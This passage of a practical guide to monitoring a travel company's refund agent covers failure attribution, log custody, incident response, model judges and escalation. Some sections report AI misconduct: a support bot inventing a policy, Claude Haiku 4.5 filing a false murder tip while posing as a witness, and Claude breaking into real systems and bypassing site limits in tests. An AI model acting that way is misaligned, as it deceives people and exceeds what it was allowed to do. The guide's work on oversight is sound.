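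Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures by hand, or 27 minutes per failure. The researchers then tested whether a language model, mainly GPT-4o, could do the same. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases. Another method was best at finding the exact step, but it was right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

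The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the one system designed by hand, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures. A client with 50 failed cases could likewise learn which part of its agent to repair first, even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

A client needs a fixed list of failure types to make such counts. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed one, called MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied 150 traces closely and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. The coordination group hardly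 applies to a single refund agent, so the travel company would need its own list, with types such as "outdated document" and "misread message".

Later methods are considerably more accurate, though their accuracy depends heavily on the test. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between decisions, tool results and messages. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tracks each error to see whether the agent later repaired it. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program to rank the steps of a failed run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on long runs.

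| Method | Failures tested | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Best method of 2025 | Who&When | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Automatically generated agent systems | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Hand-designed agent systems | 29.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | 400 simulated customer-service cases | 52.8% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 1,140 long runs, median 145 steps | 24.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 runs with planted errors | 90.9% |
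| Duan and colleagues | 218 failures that arose naturally | 27.1% |

The 90.9% is the least informative figure in the table, because planting an error can leave clues unrelated to the error itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the benchmark behind that figure and found that, in the runs of one text-game agent, no reasoning followed the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

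The customer-service cases are the closest to the travel company's. They come from the successor to the tau-bench airline test and average about 29 steps. With a plain instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the exact step in 52.5% of them, almost as often as Qi and colleagues' specialised method. A client can therefore probably get most of the benefit by giving the trace to a good general model. None of these experiments used the strongest current models, which may do better.

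The first mistake in a trace is often not the cause of the failure. Qi and colleagues labelled every mistake in 50 failed runs from older benchmarks and found 381, or about 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes other than the one decisive error in each run.

In long runs, a mistake can also survive many later checks. In one LongRCA Bench example, a travel-planning agent mistook the price of one hotel night for the price of two. It later corrected a different error in the same budget but left the hotel total wrong. Five existing methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When failures but only 3% to 13% of the long ones, though the tasks differed as well as the length. Two annotators labelling the same long run chose the same step only 40% of the time. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the customer-service runs, however, so a person who knows the refund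 policy should be able to settle most of the travel company's cases.

Some disagreements about which step caused a failure come from how the cause is defined. If the rule check in span 6 was supposed to reject expired policies, Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to span 6, because it was still avoidable until the check missed the expired policy. Under the Who&When definition, the failure is still attributed to the search in span 4. If the client maintains the policy search and the builder wrote the check, the definition determines which of them appears to be at fault.

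### Custody of the logs

The consultancy may have sent the traces to its own account with a monitoring service. If it closes that account after the contract ends, the travel company loses the records. The model provider can't replace them, because it sees only the model calls and may delete its logs after a short time.

The company should therefore store the traces itself from the first day. Storage is cheap. If each trace takes up 200 kilobytes, a month with 10,000 cases needs 2 gigabytes. The company can test the arrangement by asking a member of staff to find the trace of a particular refund from last month without the builder's help. Lander & Rogers also recommend a contractual right to read the supplier's logs, ideally in real time.

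An agent's logs can contain personal data, such as customers' names, their travel plans and sometimes an illness that led them to cancel. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it for a stated purpose, but other laws can require them to keep certain logs for a minimum period.

One compromise is to delete the conversation text after a few months but keep the amount, the policy version and the results of the rule checks for longer. These fields are still personal data if they include a booking reference. Very short retention periods are risky. If the company discovers on October 17 that its agent has used the wrong policy since September 1, the error has lasted 47 days. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, those from the first 17 days are gone.

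Whoever holds the logs may also have a reason to change them. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each record together with the code of the record before it:

code of record n = hash(code of record n − 1, content of record n)

In a simplified version, the software multiplies the previous code by 3, adds the refund in euros, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 0, refunds of €120, €180 and €95 produce the codes 23, 55 and 66. If someone later changes the first refund to €150, the codes become 53, 48 and 45, so one false entry alters every code from that point on. Real hash functions produce much longer codes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different record with the same code.

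A builder that controls the whole log could still change a record and recalculate all the codes. If the builder sends the latest code to the client every day, the client can detect such a change by comparing the log with the codes it has saved. The chain can't reveal a record that was false from the start or an event the scaffold never logged.

Deleting a customer's text would also break a simple chain. To avoid this, the software can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. It calculates the hash with a random number so that nobody can guess a short message from the hash. The company can then delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain.

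### Responding to an incident

On October 17 the Lisbon customer complains that they should have received €150, and an employee finds the expired policy in the trace.

The company first stops the agent from doing more harm. The employee knows that the old policy affects only partly used tickets, so the scaffold can send just those cases to the staff. If these are a tenth of all cases, the staff get about 33 more a day, or five to six hours of work at ten minutes each. If nobody knows the cause yet, the company should stop all refunds. It can also delay payments that are still in the 24-hour hold.

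Next, the company preserves the records before anyone repairs anything, because a programmer who immediately replaces the old policy may destroy the evidence of how it got there. The company pauses automatic deletion and copies the traces, the instructions, the scaffold's settings and the collection of documents that the agent searches. It also asks the consultancy and the model provider in writing to keep their logs.

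The company then looks for every other affected customer. The agent has handled about 15,700 cases since September 1, of which about 1,570 concerned partly used tickets. For customers who received a refund, a program can use the company's booking and payment records to compare each payment with the price of the unused flight. Some will have received too little and others too much, depending on which flight cost more. But a customer who gave up when the agent offered €120 doesn't appear in the payment records. To find these customers, the company has to search the traces for conversations in which the agent used version 7.

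The company can now correct the harm, and it shouldn't wait for a full explanation of the cause. If 800 customers were underpaid by an average of €30, the company owes them €24,000. The agent's safeguards block these payments, because the rule check rejects a second refund on the same booking and the payment system will not pay €30 under the idempotency key of the original €120. The staff therefore need a separate way to pay, with a new key for each correction. The company should also tell customers that the earlier message was wrong, because some may have relied on it. It will probably let customers it overpaid keep the money.

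To establish the cause, the investigators have to look further back than span 4. They might learn that the consultancy loaded the refund policy into the search system once, at launch, and that nobody at the travel company knew to reload it after a change. The same fault would affect every other document the company has updated since, such as its baggage rules. Running the agent repeatedly with the old and the new policy can confirm that the old document caused the wrong amount.

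Pan and colleagues recommend that organisations use FRACAS for AI incidents. This is a procedure from reliability engineering for reporting failures, analysing them and correcting their causes. They stress that an incident report needs to give the number of cases the failures came from. Thirty wrong refunds out of 1,570 would suggest an occasional misreading, while errors in nearly all cases where the two flights had different prices would suggest a fault in the policy itself.

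Finally, the company adds the Lisbon case to its regression test, with €150 as the correct answer, and runs it several times. The test has to include the policy search, because if the tester gives the model the current policy, the agent will pass even while the search still returns the old one. The two flights in the test also need different prices, because with two flights at €120 each, the old and the new policy lead to the same refund. A programmer can add a rule to the scaffold that rejects any expired document, and the company should test this rule by putting version 7 back into a copy of the system.

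## Detecting wrong answers and actions in live use

The travel company learned about its outdated refund policy from a customer's complaint, 47 days after the agent's answers became wrong. Ordinary software monitoring gave no warning because it counts crashes, error codes and slow responses, and the €120 refund produced none of these. The customer had a reply within twelve seconds. A model takes about as long to produce a wrong answer as a right one, and the model API returns both with the same success code.

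Coding agents are easier to monitor, because a program that doesn't compile fails immediately. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied in *Measuring Agents in Production* had no such quick signal. The company then has to look for indirect signs of error, most of which it can find without access to the model.

### Signals in the company's own records

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | Rough delay |
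|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks against booking and payment records | Wrong amounts, double payments | Bad advice that leads to no payment | One day |
| Reversals by staff | Decisions that an employee had to correct | Cases that no employee looks at | Days |
| Complaints | Underpayments, wrong refusals | Overpayments, customers who gave up | Days to months |
| Repeat contacts | Answers that didn't solve the problem | Wrong answers that customers believed | Days |
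| Shifts in tool use | Loops, skipped steps, a changed model | Errors present from the start | Hours to days |
| Random sample read by staff | Errors of any kind, including unforeseen ones | Rare errors | About a week |
| Model judge | Errors visible in the conversation or trace | Errors that need facts it doesn't have | Minutes |

Rule checks are the cheapest of these. Every night, a program can recalculate each refund from the booking record and the current policy, then list the payments that differ. The scaffold's much cruder check only made sure that the refund didn't exceed the price paid. The nightly program needs to get its rules from a source other than the agent's document search, or it will apply the same expired policy and find nothing wrong.

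Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so complaints reveal underpayments more often than overpayments. If the company corrects its agent only in response to complaints, the agent will gradually come to overpay customers.

A change in tool use can signal a problem before anyone knows what it is. If the agent suddenly averages two booking lookups per case instead of one, it may be repeating itself, or the booking system may have started returning incomplete data. If the number of identity checks falls while refunds stay level, the agent is probably bypassing the checks.

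### Reading a random sample

Reading thirty random cases a week takes an hour and a half at three minutes each. About a tenth of the company's cases concern partly used tickets, so the first thirty cases in September had a 96% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.9³⁰). An employee who knew the new policy would probably have noticed the wrong amount within a week or two.

A sample this small is much less likely to catch scattered errors. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the errors follow no pattern, a weekly sample of thirty cases will contain no errors 74% of the time. Reading 1,000 cases would take 50 hours and typically turn up about ten errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%.

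Reviewers should decide what the right refund was before they see anyone else's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form showed people a model judge's verdict, which drew them towards that verdict. Reviewers also miss defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently read the same 80 conversations with an ordering agent. One found 15 defects and the other found 9, and 8 of these were the same.

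### Why most of a judge's flags are false alarms

A model judge can read every case, which adds 10,000 model calls a month to the agent's 30,000. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and the judge catches 80% of the wrong refunds (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the correct ones (its specificity).

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good refunds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
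| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about one in seven. The judge wrongly flags only 5% of good refunds, but good refunds outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. If 10% of refunds were wrong, the same judge would raise 1,250 flags, and 800 of them would be right.

When errors are rare, specificity affects the reviewers' workload more than sensitivity does. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% cuts the false alarms from 495 to 99, so almost half of the flags would be right. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% adds 20 correct flags but leaves all 495 false alarms.

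Even one correct flag in seven may be good enough here, because the company receives only about 19 flags a day and a person can check them in an hour. If the judge runs while payments are still in the 24-hour hold, staff can stop most wrong refunds before the money leaves. Automatically blocking every flagged refund would be a bad idea, since it would stop about six good refunds for each wrong one.

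### Recovering the true error rate

The judge flags 5.75% of cases, but the company can't report this as its error rate, which is 1%. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a flag can arise:

flag rate = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

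Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund agent, this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.75, or 1%.

The formula uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the company can only learn by having people label a sample of cases that the judge has also graded. Small errors in these figures have large effects. If the company measured specificity as 96% instead of 95%, the formula would give an error rate of 2.3%, and if it measured 94%, the formula would give an impossible −0.3%. In the recommendation study's film data, which had only three labelled examples of one kind, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

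*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty in a judge-based estimate, including the uncertainty from the labelled sample. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled cases narrow the result to a range of 10 percentage points. That might be enough to tell a 60% success rate from an 80% one, but it's far too wide to measure an error rate of 1%. With 1,000 randomly chosen labelled refunds, the corrected estimate would be 1% plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points. Using the same labels without the judge gives a much narrower range.

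The correction is more useful for measuring change. If the flag rate rises from 5.75% to 9.5%, the error rate has risen by about 5 percentage points (3.75 ÷ 0.75), and a small mistake in the measured specificity hardly affects this estimate. The company also saves considerable money by not labeling another 1,000 cases every month. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), human-quality labels cost about 16 times as much as a judge's scores.

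All of this assumes that the judge's accuracy stays the same, but it may change when a model is replaced. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the denominator of the formula was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where 0 means the judge is no better than chance. When Fiedler used one model's figures to correct both, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence in one comparison. The travel company therefore needs a new labelled sample whenever it replaces the agent's model or the judge's.

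In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) recommend having people continuously check randomly chosen cases instead of relying on a single calibration. In their partly simulated comparison of four agents, the correction with fixed rates was off by up to 24.5 percentage points, while estimates based on random checks were within 0.3 points on average. The chance of selection can differ between cases, but the company has to know it for each one.

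For example, the staff could read all 575 flagged refunds and a random one in twenty of the cleared ones, 1,046 cases in total. They would find 80 errors among the flagged cases and, on average, one among the cleared cases they read. That one error represents 20, so the estimated total is 100 errors, or 1% of refunds. This takes about 52 hours a month. The estimate is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a purely random sample of the same size, because the staff count the flagged errors exactly and estimate only the 20 that the judge missed. They also find about 81 wrong refunds that they can correct, compared with about ten in a purely random sample.

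### How accurate model judges are

The 80% and 95% in the example are assumptions. Published results for agents range from judges that agree with people about as well as people agree with each other to a judge that prevented nothing.

Studies often report simple agreement, which is misleading when errors are rare. A judge that cleared every refund would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

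kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *AgentLTL* (2026), a model judge and a rule-based check of whether the trace supported an answer agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule accepted 20.9%. Two labellers accepting answers at random at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.09.

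*Catching One in Five* is the most relevant study for a refund agent. It compared the built-in quality control of a Singapore coffee brand's ordering agent with a thorough human review of the same conversations. Its authors work at Lumivate, the company whose agent they tested. In one batch, the automated gate that decides whether a conversation passes caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In another, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

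The judge had flagged many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so a better judge model would not have changed which conversations failed.

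The judge did worst on errors that involve several messages. If a customer says halfway through that they are allergic to dairy and then confirms an order with milk in it, the last reply looks fine on its own. Similar cases arise with a refund agent, such as when a customer first asks for a voucher and later changes their mind. Lumivate generated the conversations by computer and included many difficult ones, so the gate might do better with ordinary customers.

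Longer cases may be harder to judge in general. In an analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Judges like these would send staff many false alarms on long cases. The analysis doesn't prove that length caused the drop, since long tasks may also be harder in other ways.

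*CompliBench* (2026) tested whether judges could identify which guideline a customer-service agent broke and the exact message in which it did so. Even the strongest commercial models had only modest accuracy over whole conversations. Judges also have known biases, such as favouring longer answers and text from their own model family. The second bias is another reason to run the judge on a different model from the agent's.

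Other results are more encouraging. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model labelled errors in the traces of agents solving reasoning problems. It agreed with human annotators 88.0% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges received notes on what a correct run must achieve, and their agreement with a human rater had a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. The study counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises these figures somewhat.

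The notes probably explain much of that success. The refund staff can't write notes for each live case in advance, but they can write them for each kind of case. For partly used tickets, they might tell the judge to find the price of the cancelled flight and compare it with the refund. The company must give the judge the current policy, because if the judge relies on the policy in the trace, it will use version 7 and approve the €120.

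Many of these experiments used older judges, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the best current models may be considerably more accurate. The company can find out how accurate they are by labelling its own cases. It should also combine the judge with human review, as all the interviewed teams that used judges did. Those teams sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random share of the high-confidence ones.

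### Drift charts and alert thresholds

A drift chart plots one measure over time, such as the number of flags per day, with a limit that triggers an alert. The limit has to allow for random variation. With about 333 cases a day and a flag rate of 5.75%, the company expects 19 flags a day with a standard deviation of about 4. A common choice is a limit three standard deviations above the average, which here is 32 flags. The daily count will exceed that by chance about once a year.

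That limit detects moderate changes slowly. If the error rate triples to 3%, the expected number of flags rises only from 19 to 24 a day, because most flags are false alarms at either rate. Each day then has about a 7% chance of reaching 32 flags, so the alert takes about two weeks on average to trigger.

A cumulative chart reacts faster because it adds up small excesses:

today's total = yesterday's total + today's flags − 21.7, or 0 if the result is negative

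The 21.7 is halfway between the normal number of flags and the number the company wants to detect. When the error rate is normal, the total keeps falling back to zero. If the error rate triples, the total grows by about 2.5 a day and passes an alert limit of 20 after eight or nine days on average. This limit produces fewer than one false alarm a year.

More charts mean more false alarms. If twenty charts each give one false alarm a year, the staff will get one every two or three weeks and may stop responding. Storms and holidays also change the mix of cases, so the company should chart cancelled flights and partly used tickets separately. Each alert needs a named recipient and a simple first step, such as reading twenty of the flagged cases.

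Checking an estimate repeatedly is risky too. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A manager who watches the error rate daily and acts as soon as it looks bad will often react to chance. The researchers offer a wider interval that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it. A simpler solution is to schedule a few checks in advance.

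The Lisbon error arose because the company's policy had changed, but the agent still handled partly used tickets in September exactly as it had in August. No drift chart would have shown the error, since every line would have stayed flat. Each policy change should therefore prompt a separate check, in which someone reads the first twenty affected cases.

### When the outcome arrives weeks later

Some errors come to light only after a long time. A customer who was wrongly denied a refund may dispute the original payment with their bank a month later. Pan and colleagues describe an agent for insurance approvals whose builders learned about its mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients.

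This delay makes recent results look better than they are. Suppose 2% of customers eventually complain, but only a fifth of those complaints arrive within the first week. The company handles about 2,330 cases a week, so each week's cases will eventually lead to about 47 complaints. For the latest week's cases, it has received only nine so far. A manager who compares those nine with the 47 from a week in summer will conclude that the agent has improved.

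The company can avoid this by comparing weeks at the same age, for example by counting only complaints that arrive within 14 days of the refund. A new fault then shows up within two weeks if customers complain about it. Late complaints are still useful for testing the judge. If the company confirms 40 wrong refunds from September and the judge flagged only 12 of them, its sensitivity is probably far below 80%, at least for errors that customers complain about.

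### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor noticed that it logged them out when they switched devices. One of them asked customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI support bot. Sam wrote that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but Cursor had no such policy.

The company learned of the mistake from its customers. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that the story spread on Hacker News and Reddit and that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026), and said users were free to work on several machines. The correction took three hours, according to CX Network.

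Three hours is quick, but Cursor's customers are programmers who discuss its product in public. A traveller who is told about an invented refund rule will probably believe it and have no reason to write again, so neither complaints nor repeat contacts would reveal the error.

A rule check could catch an invented policy. The scaffold can require the model to name the policy document behind any rule it mentions, and hold back the reply if no such document exists. A judge with the full list of policies could then check whether the document really contains the rule. At Cursor, a chart of support topics might also have shown a jump in login problems and led someone to the bug behind them. The company was still investigating that bug when it apologised.

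### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages. Posing as a possible witness, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

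Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described this and several other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and considered their real-world impact minimal.

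Anthropic had trained the model, written its instructions and run the test itself, so it had far more access than any client has, but access only helps if someone looks in the right place. The instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. A monitor that looked only for violations of those instructions could easily have let the tip through, and ordinary software monitoring counts a form that goes through as a success.

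A review can miss an incident even when the company is looking for it, as happened in another search by Anthropic. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while preparing files for an outside organisation.

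It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity. A client can copy this method on a small scale by running simple filters over every trace and using a judge only on the traces the filters select.

After the false tip, Anthropic ended the test and added a validation step for future ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Having a person read a daily list of every form the model had submitted, with the text it had entered, would have been much simpler and might have exposed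 the tip within a day.

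## When and how a case passes to a person

A check or a model judge can flag a suspicious refund, but someone then has to decide what the customer is owed. Escalation means handing a case from the agent to a person with the authority to decide it. The travel company needs to choose which cases to escalate and when, and have enough staff to handle them.

### Approval, handover and later review

Under an approval rule, the agent does all the work and proposes a €240 refund, but an employee must approve it before the money is paid. In a handover, the agent stops partway through the conversation and an employee takes over, for example because the customer mentions that the other passenger has died. With later review, the agent acts alone and an employee reads the case afterwards.

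Approval can prevent a loss, but every customer has to wait for it. A handover takes the most staff time, since the employee must read the conversation and then continue it. Later review keeps nobody waiting, but it helps only where the company can still correct the mistake. The company can easily pay an extra €30 to a customer it underpaid, but it may not be able to recover an overpayment. The 24-hour hold is a compromise between approval and later review.

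Most agents rarely take irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Both figures are rough because Claude estimated them from single requests. A refund by bank transfer is hard to reverse, so approval is more worthwhile for it than for a typical tool call. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues report that even agents serving outside customers usually assist an expert, who does the final check of the output. An agent that pays refunds without human review is therefore more independent than most of the agents they studied.

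A handover also fails if the customer has to start again. The scaffold should give the employee the conversation, the booking, the reason for the escalation and anything the agent has already promised. The employee must also be able to change the outcome, not just repeat the refund policy, which the agent can already do.

### What should trigger an escalation

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
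|---|---|---|
| Amount | Any refund above €500 | Lets small errors through |
| Topic | Partly used tickets, injuries, legal threats | Misses topics that nobody listed |
| Vulnerable customer | A stranded child, a serious illness | Customers may not mention it |
| Customer's request | "Can I talk to someone?" | Some customers don't know they can ask |
| Failed check | The refund differs from the recalculated amount | Covers only what the check compares |
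| Low confidence | The agent gives its decision 60% | Agents are often confident when they are wrong |

Ordinary code can enforce the amount limit and escalate cases with failed checks. A visible button is a safer way for customers to request a person, because the model may misread an indirect request or keep trying to solve the problem itself. It is harder to detect vulnerable customers and topics that require a person. A word list will escalate a customer who writes that the queue was "killing" them and miss one who describes a medical emergency in unusual words. Using both a list and the model catches more of these cases but also produces more false alarms.

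Agents can also stop on their own to ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but cautions that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A builder should therefore let the agent ask for help but not rely on it to do so.

### Calculating the threshold

For any trigger based on probability, the company has to decide how likely an error must be before review is worth the money. Review has a price, and reviewers make mistakes of their own. The company should escalate a case when:

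probability of error × loss > cost of review + reviewer's error rate × loss

Dividing both sides by the loss gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of review ÷ loss + reviewer's error rate

Suppose ten minutes of an employee's time costs €6, a wrong decision costs €120 and reviewers get 2% of cases wrong. Review then costs less on average than leaving the case to the agent if the agent's chance of error is above 7% (6 ÷ 120 + 0.02). At a 10% chance of error, leaving the case to the agent costs €12 on average, while reviewing it costs €8.40 (€6 for the time and €2.40 for the reviewer's own errors). At 5%, leaving it to the agent costs €6 on average, which is less than the €8.40 for review.

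The threshold falls from 22% for a loss of €30 to 3% for a loss of €600, which is why a simple limit on the amount works fairly well. It never drops below 2%, however large the loss, because there's no point in passing a case to a reviewer who is more likely than the agent to get it wrong.

The company also has to decide whose losses to count. When the agent wrongly refuses a €240 refund, the customer loses €240, while the company loses nothing that day and may save money. A company that counts only its own losses will check payments carefully and leave refusals to the agent. If the company counts the customer's loss in full, the threshold for refusing a €240 claim is 4.5%.

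### Why calibration is not enough

The formula needs a probability of error for each case. The agent's stated confidence can supply one, but even well-calibrated confidence may not help decide which cases to escalate. Suppose an agent is right in 95% of cases and always reports 95% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but every case gets the same estimated 5% chance of error, which is below the threshold, so the company escalates nothing. Over 10,000 cases a month, the errors cost €60,000, while reviewing every case would cost €84,000.

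Now suppose another agent also gets 5% of cases wrong, but most of its errors fall in the tenth of cases where it is least confident. Its error rate is 41% on those cases and 1% on the rest. The company reviews the 1,000 low-confidence cases for €6,000, and the reviewers' own errors cost €2,400. Errors in the other 9,000 cases cost €10,800. The total is €19,200, less than a third of what the first agent costs, even though the two agents are equally accurate and equally well calibrated.

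Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective prediction. The model decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough and leaves the rest to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases it keeps, and selective risk is its error rate on those. The second agent has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 1%. Lowering the minimum confidence required increases coverage and usually selective risk too.

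Current evidence gives little reason to use an agent's stated confidence alone to decide when a case passes to a person. In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models did no better when they declined the tasks they were least confident about than when they declined tasks at random. GPT-5.5's discrimination score of 0.72 is better, but if one failed task were paired with one successful task, its confidence would still be at least as high for the failure in more than a quarter of pairs.

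Disagreement between repeated runs can also signal that a case should go to a person. The scaffold can ask the model for a decision three times before paying any money out, and escalate the case if the answers differ. Agent B from the earlier example gets 90% of every kind of case right and fails at random. If each answer is either "pay" or "refuse", all three agree in 73% of cases, and they agree on the wrong answer in only 0.1%. About ten errors a month then go unnoticed instead of 1,000, but the staff must decide 2,700 cases. Agent A always fails on partly used tickets, so its three answers agree and repetition catches none of these errors. A fixed rule that sends all those tickets to the staff would catch every one.

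### Conformal methods

Conformal methods turn a confidence score into a limit with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the company has collected 99 wrong refunds from past reviews. It sorts them by the confidence the agent gave at the time, from lowest to highest, takes the 90th score as its limit, and escalates every case at or below it. If the next wrong refund comes from the same mix of cases as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among them, so the rule has at least a 90% chance of escalating it.

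This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but it doesn't cap the number of cases sent to a person. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the same limit will also escalate about 90% of the good refunds. The guarantee is only an average, so the missed errors could all involve partly used tickets. It no longer holds when the mix changes, for example after a new refund policy or a change of model.

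Ren and colleagues applied the idea to agents in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model proposed several possible next actions for a robot and gave each a probability. The robot discarded every action below a minimum probability, which the researchers had set using solved examples. If one action remained, the robot carried it out, and if several remained, it asked a person to choose. This method needed less human help than rival methods to reach a given success rate. A refund agent could use the same procedure with options such as "refund the whole fare", "refund the return flight" and "refuse". The result came from household-style tasks with clear options, so the travel company would have to test whether it holds for refund disputes.

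### How many cases the staff can take

If the triggers escalate 12% of the 10,000 monthly cases and each takes ten minutes, staff spend 200 hours a month on them, or about one and a quarter full-time jobs. Approving every refund at three minutes each would take about three full-time jobs. Each escalated case takes longer because the escalated cases are the difficult ones.

Cases don't arrive evenly, so the company can't hire for the average. For a single reviewer with random arrivals, the simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average wait before a case gets attention:

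wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × time per case

Cases wait an average of 40 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, and more than three hours for one who is busy 95% of the time. Cutting a reviewer's last few hours of idle time therefore makes service much slower.

The backlog from a sudden peak in messages can last for weeks. At the 12% escalation rate, the staff receive 40 cases a day. Suppose they can decide 45. If a storm brings 2,000 extra messages, 240 of them will need a person. The staff can decide only five of these a day on top of the usual 40, so they will need 48 days to clear them.

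The company should decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. If the scaffold pays every refund after the 24-hour hold, a two-day queue means refunds go out without the review the company thinks they get. Automatic refusal is worse for customers with valid claims. The company would do better to rank the waiting cases by probability of error times loss, pay small refunds that are probably correct, and keep the rest on hold while telling those customers how long they can really expect to wait. Stranded passengers need a separate, faster queue, whatever the amount.

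Cutting review time from ten minutes to three per case lowers the cost of a review from €6 to €1.80. But if the reviewers' error rate rises from 2% to 10% as a result, the threshold rises from 7% to 11.5%, so fewer cases are worth reviewing.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All of these calculations assume that a reviewer decides independently, but data on coding agents raise doubts about that. According to *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), Anthropic's figures show that Claude Code users approved 97% of the individual commands they were asked about. Resilient Cyber gives 93%. Either rate would be fine if nearly all the commands were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Testing that would require knowing how many harmful commands they approved.

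Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. Experiments can measure it because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that announced most problems but missed a few. On the problems the aid missed, students without it responded correctly about 97% of the time, compared with about 59% for students who had it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students followed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

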